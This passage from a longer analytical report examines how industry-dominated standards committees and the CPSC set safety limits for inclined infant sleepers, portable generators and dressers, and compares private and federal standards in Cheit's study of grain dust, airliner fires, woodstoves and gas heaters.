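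On 12 July 2010 Pilarz wrote to the CPSC, asking it to create a new category for sleepers with restraints and an angle of up to 30 degrees. She warned that parents who couldn't buy an inclined sleeper might use something more dangerous instead. She also cited a newsletter that recommended raising a baby's head by 30 degrees, but the newsletter relied on 2001 guidelines that specialists had since reversed.

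The worry about substitutes was reasonable, since a parent might prop a baby up with pillows or use a car seat. The CPSC accepted this concern and told Fisher-Price that inclined sleepers belonged in "another or new ASTM standard". The agency's revised proposal, *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles* (2012), excluded hammocks and other inclined products, and everyone who commented on the exclusion supported it.

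The final bassinet rule allowed slopes of up to 10 degrees. ASTM International's *ASTM F3118-15* (2015), the first standard for inclined sleepers, defined them as products with a sleeping angle of more than 10 degrees and set an upper limit of 30. The subcommittee could therefore have debated 15, 20 or 25 degrees, but a limit of 10 would have left the standard no products to cover.

### Who wrote the standard

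Steinwachs, who had helped develop the Rock 'n Play, chaired the subcommittee. ASTM's rules let manufacturers' employees fill up to half the seats on a committee, compared with ANSI's one-third cap for safety standards. Consultants and testing laboratories don't count towards ASTM's cap, even if manufacturers provide most of their business. According to the Press Herald, industry representatives made up more than half of the membership and outnumbered the consumer advocates and AAP representatives who objected to the standard. "We shout into the wind a lot," said Nancy Cowles, a member from the consumer group Kids in Danger.

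CPSC staff took part from 2011, though for years they had no vote. They later told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that ASTM had no written rationale for 30 degrees. Early discussions had started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and applied a "safety factor". Steinwachs gave the same reasoning for the product's design.

By the time ASTM published the standard, Fisher-Price had received several warnings:

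- In June 2010 Australia's consumer regulator told the company that promoting the product for sleep was at odds with accepted best practice.
- In May 2011 a report from Britain's Royal College of Midwives said that parents must not use it as a cot, because babies must always sleep flat on their backs. A colleague forwarded this report to Pilarz and Steinwachs.
- In 2011 Health Canada refused to let the company market it as a sleeper.
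- In February 2013 Roy Benaroch, an American paediatrician, wrote that using it for routine sleep was unsafe.

Fisher-Price told Benaroch that the product complied with "all applicable standards". At the time no American standard limited its angle.

### How the limit nearly became law

For most products, the CPSC must rely on an adequate voluntary standard if companies generally follow it. But section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the CPSC to write mandatory standards for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers. Each must be "substantially the same as" the voluntary standard, or stricter if the CPSC concludes that this would further reduce the risk of injury.

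The voluntary standard therefore sets a minimum for federal law. If ASTM's limit is 30 degrees, the CPSC can adopt 30, or 10 if it finds that 10 would prevent more injuries, but it cannot adopt 35. The agency doesn't need ASTM's permission to adopt a stricter limit, but it must justify one, which is harder when nobody has studied the product.

CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Inclined Sleep Products* (2017) proposed to adopt the ASTM standard, including the 30-degree limit, and to change only the definition of an "accessory". The agency knew of 657 incidents, including 14 deaths, and its staff thought the voluntary standard addressed them. The AAP objected that a standard might give parents the mistaken impression that the products "have been proven safe". In Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on the safety of infant inclined sleep products*, consumer groups supported a strong mandatory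 standard but raised concerns about the whole class of products.

In May 2018 CPSC staff told the subcommittee that the count of deaths between 2008 and 2017 had risen from 9 to 17. On 5 June Steinwachs chaired a task group call about the deaths. CPSC's *Log of Meeting* (2018) lists thirteen outside participants, at least three of them from Fisher-Price. The group discussed making restraints compulsory and rewording the warnings, but the log contains no mention of any discussion of the angle.

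By September the subcommittee's chair was Joel Taft, another Fisher-Price engineer, who had taken the notes on one of the company's calls with Deegear in 2009. The CPSC log of that month's meeting shows that the task group agreed to hold a vote on requiring restraints and worked on a label suggested by the agency's staff. The regulator, like the manufacturers, was still trying to make a 30-degree sleeper safer instead of asking whether babies should sleep in one.

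### The Mannen study

The CPSC then hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, to study the effects of the incline. Her study cost $248,000, less than 1 per cent of the $35 million that Fisher-Price earned from the Rock 'n Play worldwide in 2017.

*Supplemental Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Infant Sleep Products* (Pollitzer and House, 2019) describes how Mannen's team tested ten babies on a crib mattress at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and in seven inclined sleep products. The researchers placed each baby on its back and on its front for at least 60 seconds, stopping early if its blood oxygen fell below 95 per cent. Skin sensors recorded how hard the baby's muscles were working.

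The babies' abdominal muscles worked significantly harder on the mattress at 20 degrees than on a flat surface. There were fewer differences at 10 degrees. Oxygen readings suggested a higher risk of suffocation when babies lay face down in the inclined products, and there was some evidence that the products made rolling over easier. Mannen concluded that a baby who rolled over by accident would probably struggle to keep its face clear, tire and then suffocate. She judged none of the tested products safe for sleep.

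The study observed ten babies for about a minute in each position, so it could not show how often such deaths occur. It inferred exhaustion from muscle activity instead of watching it develop overnight, and it didn't test any mattress angle between 10 and 20 degrees. Mannen recommended more research on that range, but CPSC staff thought it unnecessary because a surface of 10 degrees or less was the safest choice. The 10-degree limit was partly a convention too, since it already applied to bassinets, and Canada used 7. But it had better support than 30, because researchers had at least tested babies at 10 degrees and found little difference from a flat bed.

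Fisher-Price had its own evidence. In 2017, two specialists it had hired for a lawsuit measured oxygen levels in six babies for 45 minutes in the Rock 'n Play and found no sign of breathing risk. In April 2018, Exponent, a consulting firm working for the company, calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. CPSC staff objected that Exponent had used crib sales figures, which badly undercounted the cribs in use because families hand them down. If 100 babies die in a million cribs, the death rate looks like one in 10,000, but it is one in 30,000 if three babies use each crib in turn.

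### The recall and the death counts

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the CPSC can publish about a named company without that company's agreement. In early 2019 the agency accidentally sent Consumer Reports data that identified the manufacturers of sleepers in which babies had died. On 1 April the magazine asked the CPSC for comment, and on 8 April it published its findings. Fisher-Price and the CPSC announced the recall on 12 April. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform found that neither had planned a recall before the magazine's inquiry. Kids II, another manufacturer, recalled nearly 700,000 sleepers later that month.

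The published death counts cover different products and periods:

| Date | Who gave the figure | What it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | CPSC | All inclined sleepers, January 2005 to September 2016 | 14 |
| February 2018 | Fisher-Price, reporting to the CPSC | Rock 'n Play | 14 |
| 5 April 2019 | CPSC safety alert | Babies who rolled over in a Rock 'n Play since 2015 | 10 |
| 8 April 2019 | Consumer Reports | Rock 'n Play | At least 29 |
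| 12 April 2019 | CPSC recall notice | Rock 'n Play | Over 30 |
| October 2019 | Pollitzer and House | All inclined sleepers, reports received from October 2016 to June 2019 | 59 |
| December 2019 | Consumer Reports | All inclined sleepers | At least 73 |
| June 2021 | House Committee on Oversight and Reform | Rock 'n Play | More than 50 |

The 73 deaths are the 14 in the 2017 proposal plus the 59 that became known afterwards. Consumer Reports later linked the Rock 'n Play to 19 deaths that the CPSC had not included in the 73. After the recall, the CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock n Play as Tragedies Mount* reported eight more deaths and warned that many of the sleepers might still be in homes.

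These infants died in the sleepers, but the sleepers did not necessarily cause every death. Of the 59 reports, 28 were unclear or contradictory and eight contained little detail. Eighteen described babies who suffocated, or could not breathe because of their position, after being placed on their backs. Eleven of these babies were unrestrained, but one died in its restraints with its chin on its chest, which suggests that compulsory restraints would not have prevented every death. Fisher-Price said it did not believe the product had caused any of the deaths.

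### From 30 degrees to 10

In May 2019 the CPSC told the subcommittee that warnings alone were not enough. ASTM International (2019) reported that the subcommittee then set aside its draft changes and would consider larger ones. That October, CPSC staff recommended a federal limit of 10 degrees and a requirement that otherwise unregulated infant sleep products meet the bassinet standard. According to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Staff Seeks Minimal Incline Angle in Updated Infant Sleep NPR* (2019), the proposal would effectively ban inclined sleepers.

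The CPSC published the proposal in November 2019. Eight months later, Kish (2020) complained on behalf of the agency's staff in *ASTM F15.18 Infant Inclined Sleep Products* that the subcommittee had not met to discuss it. Members were still arguing in May 2021, when, according to the CPSC (2021) meeting log, some did not want to require compliance with the bassinet standard and others warned that an angle limit alone would permit designs with known hazards.

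The CPSC issued its final rule in June 2021 without waiting for them to agree. Congress went further in 2022 with the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which banned products inclined more than 10 degrees that their makers intend, market or design for babies under one to sleep in.

### "Met all applicable standards"

Fisher-Price's main public defence was that the Rock 'n Play met every applicable American regulation and safety standard, which appears to be true. CPSC staff wrote in 2019 that the sleepers involved in the deaths met the ASTM standard, and gave that as a reason to abandon their plan to adopt the standard.

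Another manufacturer, Dorel, told Congress that it had consulted no doctor or scientist about its inclined sleepers because it designed products to ASTM's specifications, which it said the medical community had helped develop. But ASTM did not require medical advice, the AAP had opposed this standard, and the subcommittee had never obtained the medical judgement that Dorel was relying on.

### Which part of the process failed

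Manufacturers had too many votes, but a better-balanced subcommittee might not have solved the problem, because members who thought babies should sleep flat had no good option on the ballot. With enough seats, paediatricians and consumer groups could have blocked the standard, but inclined sleepers would then have had no angle limit, because the CPSC had removed them from the bassinet rule. If these groups had held a majority, they could have passed a 20-degree limit, which would have excluded the Rock 'n Play, but Mannen later found signs of danger at that angle too.

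The chairmanship gave Fisher-Price influence over the agenda, and the subcommittee adopted its engineers' reasoning about car seats. But Taft gave up the chair in spring 2019, and the subcommittee still left the 10-degree proposal pending for months under a new chair. The CPSC had also proposed the 30-degree limit in 2017, although it sold no sleepers and the law allowed it to choose a stricter limit.

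A lack of evidence explains more of the CPSC's behaviour. Its staff recommended a 10-degree limit less than a month after Mannen's final report, though the growing number of deaths and the publicity also pushed them towards a lower limit. Fisher-Price could easily have paid for a study like Mannen's before 2009. American law did not require one, so babies used the product for almost ten years before anyone tested whether they could breathe safely if they rolled over.

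Creating a separate category probably did the most damage. It removed a limit that would have banned the product and let a subcommittee whose scope began at 10 degrees choose the new limit. Elliot Kaye, a CPSC commissioner, said in 2019 that the agency had been wrong to allow a separate standard.

By 2011, eight years before Mannen's study, Health Canada had refused to let Fisher-Price sell the Rock 'n Play for sleep. It judged the product under its existing bassinet rules because it did not accept that a steeper slope made a bassinet a new kind of product. The Press Herald reports that Health Canada knew of no deaths or injuries in the version sold there as a "soothing seat", but this is weak evidence about the design because Canada is a much smaller market.

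## Portable generators and furniture tip-overs

The CPSC has less freedom to regulate most consumer products than it had with infant sleepers, because it must first consider the industry's voluntary standard. In two recent cases, carbon monoxide from portable generators and dressers tipping over onto children, the agency was preparing its own rule while standards committees worked on the same hazard.

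### When the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard

According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023), if companies have adopted and implemented a voluntary standard for a risk, the agency can legally issue its own rule only if it finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or that substantial compliance is unlikely. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

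An industry that wants to avoid a federal rule therefore needs a standard that is both adequate and widely followed. Suppose a standard would prevent 90 of every 100 deaths if all products met it, but only 40 per cent do. It prevents about 36 deaths, and the CPSC can point to poor compliance. If compliance rises to 90 per cent, the standard prevents 81 deaths, and the agency has to argue that the remaining 19 deaths make it inadequate. The statute sets no percentage for "adequately" or "substantial", so both sides can dispute whether a standard qualifies.

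### Two standards for one gas

Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and a portable generator emits hundreds of times as much of it as a petrol car. People often run generators during power cuts, sometimes in a garage or basement. The CPSC knows of at least 1,332 people in the United States who died of carbon monoxide poisoning from portable generators between 2004 and 2021, an average of 74 a year.

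Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products and writes safety standards, convened a panel on generators in 2002. CPSC staff sat on the panel without a vote. The CPSC began its own rulemaking in 2006. UL issued its first generator standard, UL 2201, in 2009, but according to CPSC's *Portable Generators* (2013), the agency's staff were still recommending requirements on carbon monoxide four years later.

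In November 2016 the CPSC proposed to cap carbon monoxide emissions from portable generators at 75, 150 or 300 grams an hour, depending on the engine (Safety+Health, *CPSC extends comment period for rule on portable generators*). UL added carbon monoxide requirements to its standard in January 2018. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA), whose technical committee had started work in late 2016, added its own to its standard, G300, that April. ANSI approved both standards, although they set different limits for the same hazard.

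| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 |
|---|---|---|
| Who voted | UL's standards technical panel | A canvass committee, which PGMA balloted |
| Shut-off level, average over ten minutes | 150 ppm | 400 ppm |
| Shut-off level, single reading | 400 ppm | 800 ppm |
| Cap on emissions | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Tamper resistance and self-checks for the sensor | None | Required |
| Simulated deaths averted | 99.99% | 86.6% |
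| Estimated share of generators complying, 2022 | 5% | 30% |

The CPSC describes both groups of voters as stakeholders with varied interests and backgrounds. The two processes differ more clearly in who controlled the draft, since G300 came from the manufacturers' own association.

If carbon monoxide above a generator rises from zero by 20 ppm a minute, the ten-minute average reaches UL's shut-off limit after 12.5 minutes and PGMA's after 25. If the concentration instead levels off at 350 ppm, a generator that follows UL's standard shuts off, but one that follows PGMA's G300 can run until it is out of fuel.

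UL's emissions cap slows the build-up of carbon monoxide. CPSC staff estimated that the 2016 proposal's limit of 150 grams an hour would cut emissions from the engines it covered by about 90 per cent, which implies that they were emitting roughly 1,500 grams an hour. At that rate, the concentration in a sealed 400-cubic-metre house with evenly mixed air would reach 400 ppm in about seven minutes, compared with nearly an hour and a quarter at 150 grams an hour.

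### How the simulations worked

CPSC staff and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, tested the two standards against 511 deaths that occurred in houses or similar buildings from 2004 to 2012. They represented the buildings with 37 model houses and three detached garages, then ran about 140,000 simulations, varying the generator's size and location across 28 kinds of weather.

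NIST's CONTAM program divides a building into zones and calculates how air carries gas between them and outdoors. The team could then estimate how much carbon monoxide the occupants would have absorbed if the generator had met each standard. The level in a person's blood keeps rising after the engine stops, and in most of NIST's tests in a real house it peaked hours later. Someone can therefore die or be badly injured even after the generator shuts off, if it shuts off too late.

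With G300 generators, about 69 of the 511 people would still have died, and 54 survivors would have needed hospital care. With UL 2201 generators, almost nobody would have died, and three would have gone to hospital.

The agency had opened its plan for the simulations to public comment in 2019. PGMA sent 41 comments, according to Product Safety Letter (2019), on topics including outdoor use, the weather, the position of doors and windows, and how people would react to a shut-off. It also reasonably suggested that the CPSC test its own 2016 proposal the same way.

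UL's figure of 99.99 per cent is a best case because the simulations assumed that every shut-off worked. Dust or corrosion could disable a sensor and prevent the shut-off, and UL 2201 had no requirements to guard against this.

The simulations probably also overstated G300's effectiveness. Only 8 of the 511 deaths, less than 2 per cent, involved a generator that stayed outdoors, compared with 6 per cent of all recorded deaths. Wind can keep carbon monoxide around an outdoor generator below the shut-off level while exhaust drifts into the house. Three people died in one incident with a G300 generator running outside near a home. NIST ran two G300 generators in an attached garage with its main door fully open, and neither shut off. In one test, the gas reaching the living space would have bound 27 to 37 per cent of the occupants' haemoglobin, enough to cause severe headaches, vomiting and confusion.

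### How many manufacturers complied

CPSC staff estimated that 30 per cent of generators met G300's sensor and shut-off requirements in 2022, and that one-sixth of those also met UL's emissions cap. PGMA replied that more than 68 per cent of the generators its members shipped complied with G300's shut-off requirement by the end of that year. PGMA's figure covers only its members, who were a small fraction of the 110 manufacturers but accounted for a substantial share of sales. If they sold 70 per cent of all generators and no other manufacturer complied, the overall compliance rate would be about 48 per cent.

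The dispute affects the legal case for the rule more than the economic one. The CPSC estimated that its revised rule would return about $7 in benefits for every $1 of cost, and $3.56 even if 80 per cent of generators already met G300. But at 80 per cent, the agency would struggle to argue that substantial compliance was unlikely, and would have to base its legal case on the deaths that G300 doesn't prevent.

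Consumer Reports (2023) credited the voluntary standards with improving the technology but stressed, as the CPSC had, that deaths had not fallen substantially. This is weak evidence against the standards, because a generator lasts about eleven years. The CPSC estimated that more than 91 per cent of the generators in use in 2022 did not meet them, so the death counts up to 2021 mostly reflect older designs.

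### The manufacturers' objections

The 2016 proposal relied on lower emissions alone. PGMA and several manufacturers argued that automatic shut-off was more feasible and reliable, that the limits reflected what engines could achieve rather than what was safe, and that consumers might think a cleaner generator was safe to run indoors. They also warned that fuel injection and catalysts could make engines less durable, and PGMA said the hotter exhaust could cause burns and fires.

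The CPSC accepted part of this. Its revised proposal of April 2023 combined UL's emissions cap and shut-off levels with G300's requirements for durable, tamper-resistant sensors. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2023), which represents small businesses within the federal government, noted that the proposal was stricter than either voluntary standard. It had complained in 2017 that the original version would burden small firms disproportionately.

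The manufacturers now had their shut-off but also faced UL's cap. Champion Power Equipment's *#GenerateAction* (2024) told customers that the rule would "effectively ban" the generators on store shelves, and that G300 already protected people in 98.3 per cent of carbon monoxide incidents. That figure is not directly comparable with the CPSC's 86.6 per cent, because Champion counted incidents and the CPSC counted deaths in simulated houses.

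The claim about a ban had some basis, since about 95 per cent of generators did not meet the cap and manufacturers would have had only 180 days to change them. However, at least one manufacturer already certified products to both standards, and the CPSC expected two other firms' models to meet the cap. The agency estimated that the rule would cost about $39 per generator, when the average price was $1,000. The upgrade could raise the price of the cheapest models by as much as 23 per cent.

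The CPSC also considered a rule based on G300 with a few improvements, which it estimated would result in 372 more deaths over 30 years than its own proposal. PGMA could reasonably argue that its standard would prevent most deaths, and the CPSC could reasonably respond that it would still allow too many. The simulations could not be used to decide how many deaths made a standard inadequate.

### Where the generator rule stands

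The CPSC's generator rulemaking is unfinished twenty years after it began. According to CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, part of the federal government's 2026 agenda, the rule is at the final stage, but staff are assessing whether to adopt the UL and PGMA standards. Staff planned to take the next step in May 2026 by sending the commissioners a notice that would release the data behind the 2023 proposal. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists nothing about generators between 25 June and 6 August.

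The statement also refers to a 2023 edition of G300, newer than the one the CPSC simulated. If the agency let manufacturers choose between the two standards, most would presumably choose G300, which is cheaper to meet. Such a rule would prevent many deaths by extending the shut-off requirement to firms that have ignored it, but the emissions cap would remain optional.

### From 50 pounds to 60

A dresser tips forward when the weight in front of its front feet outweighs the weight behind them. A child who opens several drawers and climbs on one can easily tip it over. ASTM International's standard for dressers and similar furniture, F2057, was meant to reproduce this, but for years it tested under favourable conditions, with an empty unit on a hard, level floor. The unit had to stay upright with all its drawers open, and then with 50 pounds on one open drawer and the others closed. The 2019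 edition extended the standard to units between 27 and 30 inches tall but kept the 50-pound weight.

The conditions of a tip-over test can matter more than the test weight. Suppose an empty dresser weighs 100 pounds and its centre of gravity is 8 inches behind its front feet, so it resists tipping with a turning force of 800 inch-pounds. A 50-pound weight on a drawer edge 12 inches in front of the feet exerts 600 inch-pounds, so the dresser passes. If the tester opens all the drawers and the centre of gravity moves forward to 6 inches behind the feet, the resistance falls to 600. Carpet tilts the dresser slightly, which might move the centre of gravity forward another half inch and cut the resistance to 550, and the dresser would then fall under the same 50 pounds.

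Parents Against Tip-overs, a group of parents whose children had died under falling furniture, wanted tests that reflected how children use dressers. Some members joined the ASTM subcommittee, where they worked alongside manufacturers, consumer groups and CPSC staff. The group also campaigned for a federal law.

The revised standard, F2057-23, has three tests, which CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) describes:

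- With every door and drawer open on a level floor, the unit must stand for 30 seconds. If at least half of its storage space is open, the tester loads the drawers with 8.5 pounds per cubic foot to represent clothes.
- The unit must withstand a horizontal pull of 10 pounds at a handhold no more than 56 inches high.
- With every door and drawer open and a 0.43-inch block tilting the unit forward as carpet would, it must hold 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer.

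Sixty pounds is roughly the 95th-percentile weight for a child on their sixth birthday. The ASTM standard covers units at least 27 inches tall that weigh at least 30 pounds and have at least 3.2 cubic feet of enclosed storage. ASTM took the storage figure from the smallest unit of that height known to have killed someone. The CPSC also had reports of smaller units tipping over without killing anyone, so the storage limit is based on deaths rather than on all reported tip-overs.

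### Congress sets a deadline

The CPSC published its own rule on 25 November 2022, before ASTM had finished, to take effect the following May. On 29 December President Biden signed the STURDY Act, which gave ASTM's committee a way to replace the CPSC's rule.

The act required tests to simulate children weighing up to 60 pounds and to account for carpet, loaded drawers, several open drawers and moving forces. If ASTM or a similar organisation published a standard within 60 days that the CPSC agreed met these requirements, the agency had to make it mandatory in place of any rule of its own. Otherwise the CPSC had a year to issue a rule under the act.

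ASTM approved F2057-23 on 1 February 2023, 34 days after the signing. Six days later Parents Against Tip-overs and the American Home Furnishings Alliance, a trade association, jointly asked the CPSC to consider the standard as a mandatory rule. Kids in Danger, Consumer Reports, a retailers' association and an independent safety expert also supported it. The parents' group wrote that the problem had gone unresolved for far too long and that the standard would make dressers "much more stable".

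On 19 April the commissioners voted three to one to adopt it, and it became binding on furniture made after 1 September. Mondaq's *CPSC Finally Provides Regulatory Certainty on Clothing Storage Units* describes the vote as ending months of uncertainty for the industry. Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. thought the agency had given up too much, and in the title of his statement he called the decision a "grave error" that increased children's risk of dying.

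The tests provide some support for his view. The CPSC's own rule had combined open drawers, clothing, carpet and the force of a climbing child in one assessment. ASTM used the same density of clothing and a similar allowance for carpet but divided the conditions among separate tests. Its loaded-drawer test includes no weight to represent a child. CPSC staff compared the 10-pound pull with a study of children aged two to five, who could pull with 6 to 26 pounds of force, so a strong child could pull more than twice as hard as the test does.

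CPSC staff mostly wrote that the commissioners "could conclude" that F2057-23 met each requirement of the act. Meeting those requirements does not establish that the standard would protect children as well as the rule it replaced. Its broad support is still good evidence that it was a large improvement on the 2019 edition, since the bereaved parents who backed it had no commercial reason to accept a weak test. However, they may have preferred a slightly weaker standard that the industry supported to a stricter one that manufacturers might fight in court.

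### What the threat of regulation changed

UL's panel had existed for almost fifteen years before the CPSC proposed specific limits on generators in 2016. The agency's general announcement in 2006 had not led UL to add carbon monoxide requirements to its standard, but both UL and PGMA added them within a year and a half of the proposal. Sensor technology may also have improved by then, but the timing fits the prediction that a committee will change its position when its fallback changes. The CPSC's proposal gave manufacturers a reason to write a standard at least good enough to cite in arguing against a federal rule.

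The threat did less to make firms follow the standards. One manufacturer forecast a large rise in compliance with G300 in 2021 and reported a year later that it had missed its target. Competition between UL and PGMA also gave firms an easier option, and six times as many generators met G300's sensor and shut-off requirements as met UL's cap. But the competition also helped, because each body dealt with problems the other had missed, and the CPSC could combine their work.

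Furniture makers faced a firmer threat, because a federal rule was due within months and Congress had set a deadline and minimum requirements for any standard that could replace it. The act also made the replacement standard binding, so nobody had to wait to see whether firms would comply. The committee still benefited from writing the standard, because it could choose any tests that met the act's requirements, including tests less demanding than the CPSC's.

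Since 2025 the CPSC has been much less able to make threats. President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners that May, and one of the two remaining Republicans resigned in August. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* reports that this left Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only commissioner, and that the agency's 2026 budget request funded 459 employees, down from about 545 in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

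In September 2025 the CPSC withdrew four proposed rules, but not the generator rule (Federal Register, 2025). It said it would now act only where mandatory standards were "truly necessary". Generator manufacturers that have put off redesigning their engines therefore have less reason to expect a federal emissions cap than they had in 2023. Retailers could still refuse to stock generators without a shut-off, but few buyers are likely to ask how much carbon monoxide an engine emits. The CPSC's compliance estimates date from 2022, so they can't be used to tell whether manufacturers have slowed down since.

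Dresser makers are less free to wait, because F2057-23 is already law. CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* explains that ASTM can revise the standard, but a revision becomes mandatory only if the agency accepts it. If a later committee proposed an easier test, children's protection would depend on whether the CPSC rejected it.

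## Studies comparing private and public safety standards

Macondo and the Rock 'n Play attracted investigators because people died, and the boiler code is well known partly because explosions became rare. Cases chosen for their outcomes can show how a committee goes wrong, but not how often. They can also make a common feature of committees look like a cause of failure.

To find out whether safety limits fail more often when producers dominate the committees that set them, an investigator also needs to study limits that nobody complained about. Suppose 1,000 committees each set a limit and 50 of the limits fail badly. Producers dominated 40 of the 50 committees whose limits failed and 760 of the 950 whose limits held up. The failure rate was therefore 5 per cent both with producers in charge (40 out of 800) and without them (10 out of 200). An investigator who studied only the 50 failures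 would find that producers dominated 40 of the committees, and might wrongly blame them.

In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) tried to look beyond scandals by comparing private standards with government rules for the same hazards. At the time, ANSI listed about 900 safety and health standards, but most writing about private standards was anecdotal.

### Four hazards with two standards each

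Cheit chose to study grain elevators, fires on airliners, woodstoves and gas space heaters. For each, a private body and a federal agency had both written a standard, so he could use one as a benchmark for the other. He carried out 72 detailed interviews, mostly with people involved in the standards.

He picked private bodies with good reputations to see how well private standard-setting could work, and meant to leave out trade associations. The gas heater case is a partial exception, because a division of the American Gas Association, a trade association, ran the committee's affairs. The government agencies he chose included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was well regarded, and the CPSC, which he thought might be close to the worst example available.

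| Hazard | Private standard | Federal rule | Which was stricter | Which fitted the hazard better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain dust explosions | NFPA: remove dust "concurrently with operations" | OSHA: act when dust is one-eighth of an inch deep in priority areas | OSHA on dust, NFPA on some equipment | OSHA |
| Fires in airliner cabins | NFPA: an extinguisher within 30 feet of every passenger | FAA: fewer extinguishers, but smoke detectors in lavatories | NFPA on extinguishers, FAA on detection | Neither clearly |
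| Woodstove fires | UL: fire and strength tests, plus labels | CPSC: labels and instructions only | UL | UL, though both ignored creosote |
| Carbon monoxide from gas heaters | ANSI committee: many tests, with an oxygen sensor optional | CPSC: sensor compulsory | CPSC on the sensor, the committee on everything else | CPSC |

The last two columns simplify Cheit's judgements, which rest on interviews, technical arguments and rough estimates of costs and benefits.

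### Grain dust and the missing number

Explosions in grain elevators, the tall buildings where companies store and move grain, tend to happen in stages. A small first blast shakes loose the dust on floors and rafters, and that dust fuels much bigger explosions. A layer of dust one-hundredth of an inch thick can spread the flame. Between 1976 and 1987, 273 explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people.

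The NFPA's standard required operators to remove dust "concurrently with operations" but set no limit on the amount of dust. When OSHA tried to cite operators under it, the commission that hears appeals found the wording too vague to enforce.

A committee member from a major grain company told Cheit that the committee would accept a more specific requirement if somebody could make it scientifically logical. But the same standard required operators to clean grain driers every 168 hours, which the committee chose because it is the number of hours in a week. Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the committee, already used a limit of one-eighth of an inch in its own facilities. So did Factory Mutual, an insurance group with a seat on the committee.

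Cheit suspects that the real obstacle to a numerical limit was the risk of lawsuits. The two largest explosions of 1977 had each led to settlements of about $25 million. If the standard contained a number, an injured worker's lawyer could measure the dust and show a jury that the operator had exceeded the limit. Some members also thought that cleaning was a matter for managers. The committee reached a lowest-common-denominator outcome, although at least two organisations on it were willing to follow a stricter limit themselves. They may have preferred an internal target, which they could miss on a busy day, to a published limit that others could hold them to.

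OSHA took ten years to set a limit on the depth of grain dust. It began after five grain facilities exploded in one week in December 1977, killing 59 people. A National Academy of Sciences panel suggested acting when dust reached one sixty-fourth of an inch. OSHA chose one-eighth of an inch, the limit some companies already used, and its final rule applied it only to three priority areas.

Cheit estimated the benefits of OSHA's dust rule at $143 million to $286 million a year, while estimates of its annual cost ranged from $113 million to $240 million. He thought the rule was probably worthwhile, but the ranges overlap, so its costs may have exceeded its benefits. A federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether the dust limit was economically feasible.

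Even a fall in explosions would not have settled the argument, because modern machinery and better elevator design had also reduced the risk to workers, according to OSHA's later review of the standard.

The NFPA committee was much stricter about equipment. It required electrical devices to pass tests in dust clouds thicker than those found in many parts of a grain elevator. Engineers on the committee treated this as a technical question and went ahead despite the cost.

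### More fire extinguishers than the government wanted

In June 1983 a fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 people. Congress pressed the FAA to act, and the agency finished a new rule less than ten months after proposing it. Airlines had to install smoke detectors in lavatories, put automatic extinguishers in lavatory waste bins and carry more hand-held extinguishers, at least two of them containing Halon, a gas that interrupts combustion.

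The NFPA had already drafted a stricter requirement for hand-held extinguishers. The FAA official responsible for the rule did not learn of this standard until the NFPA mentioned it in a public comment, even though two FAA employees sat on the NFPA's committee.

Neither the FAA nor the NFPA had a scientific basis for its number. An FAA official said that the staff had looked at wide-bodied aircraft and decided that "we need another extinguisher for every one hundred people". An engineer on the NFPA committee admitted that its figures were nothing like Newton's law.

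The FAA estimated that its rule would cost $13.8 million and bring $42.8 million in benefits. The estimate assumed two catastrophic cabin fires every ten years, based on the Air Canada fire and one in 1973 on a Brazilian airliner near Paris. If only one such fire were likely, the benefits could fall to about $21 million. If the new equipment also prevented only half as much damage as the FAA assumed, they would fall to about $11 million, less than the cost. Cheit doubted that either standard's benefits exceeded its costs.

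Neither body required a cheaper improvement either, a flexible hose that lets the crew aim under seats and overhead. One airline's tests suggested that a hose could make an extinguisher almost ten times as effective. The FAA did not want to reopen its proposal. The NFPA permitted hoses but did not require them, partly because it relied on UL's general standard for extinguishers, which UL would not change for a market as small as aircraft.

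This pair is Cheit's best evidence that a private committee can be stricter than a regulator. But he found no sign that airlines or aircraft manufacturers used the NFPA's standard. Committee members may find it easier to vote for a strict limit when they don't expect anyone to follow it.

### Stoves, heaters and the careless user

UL had tested woodstoves for more than 25 years before it published its standard in 1979. In its main test, a technician places the stove at the manufacturer's chosen distance from a wall and fires it. The stove passes if the exposed wall gets no more than 117°F (65°C) hotter than the room, and the label gives that distance as safe. Some of UL's other limits were educated guesses. For example, UL tests glass doors by swinging a two-inch steel ball at them from about 45 degrees, an angle that one of its engineers said "seemed about right".

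The CPSC became involved after a retired chemist who sold stoves complained about poor labels. The agency had neither the money nor the expertise to write its own fire test, so it required labels and instructions and accepted UL's method for measuring safe distances. By the agency's figures, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about 7 per cent of stove fires. A CPSC specialist told Cheit that informing consumers usually achieves a reduction of about 2 per cent.

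The voluntary standard also reached more stoves than the compulsory one. UL's standard covered roughly 10 per cent of new stoves in 1978 and 80 per cent by late 1980, when the CPSC published its proposal. Building codes and liability insurers encouraged certification, and the prospect of a federal rule may have helped. Compliance with the CPSC's rule was about 70 per cent at best and possibly below 50 per cent, because the agency struggled to reach small family firms and the rule was loosely worded. For example, it required labels to be "legible" but set no minimum letter size.

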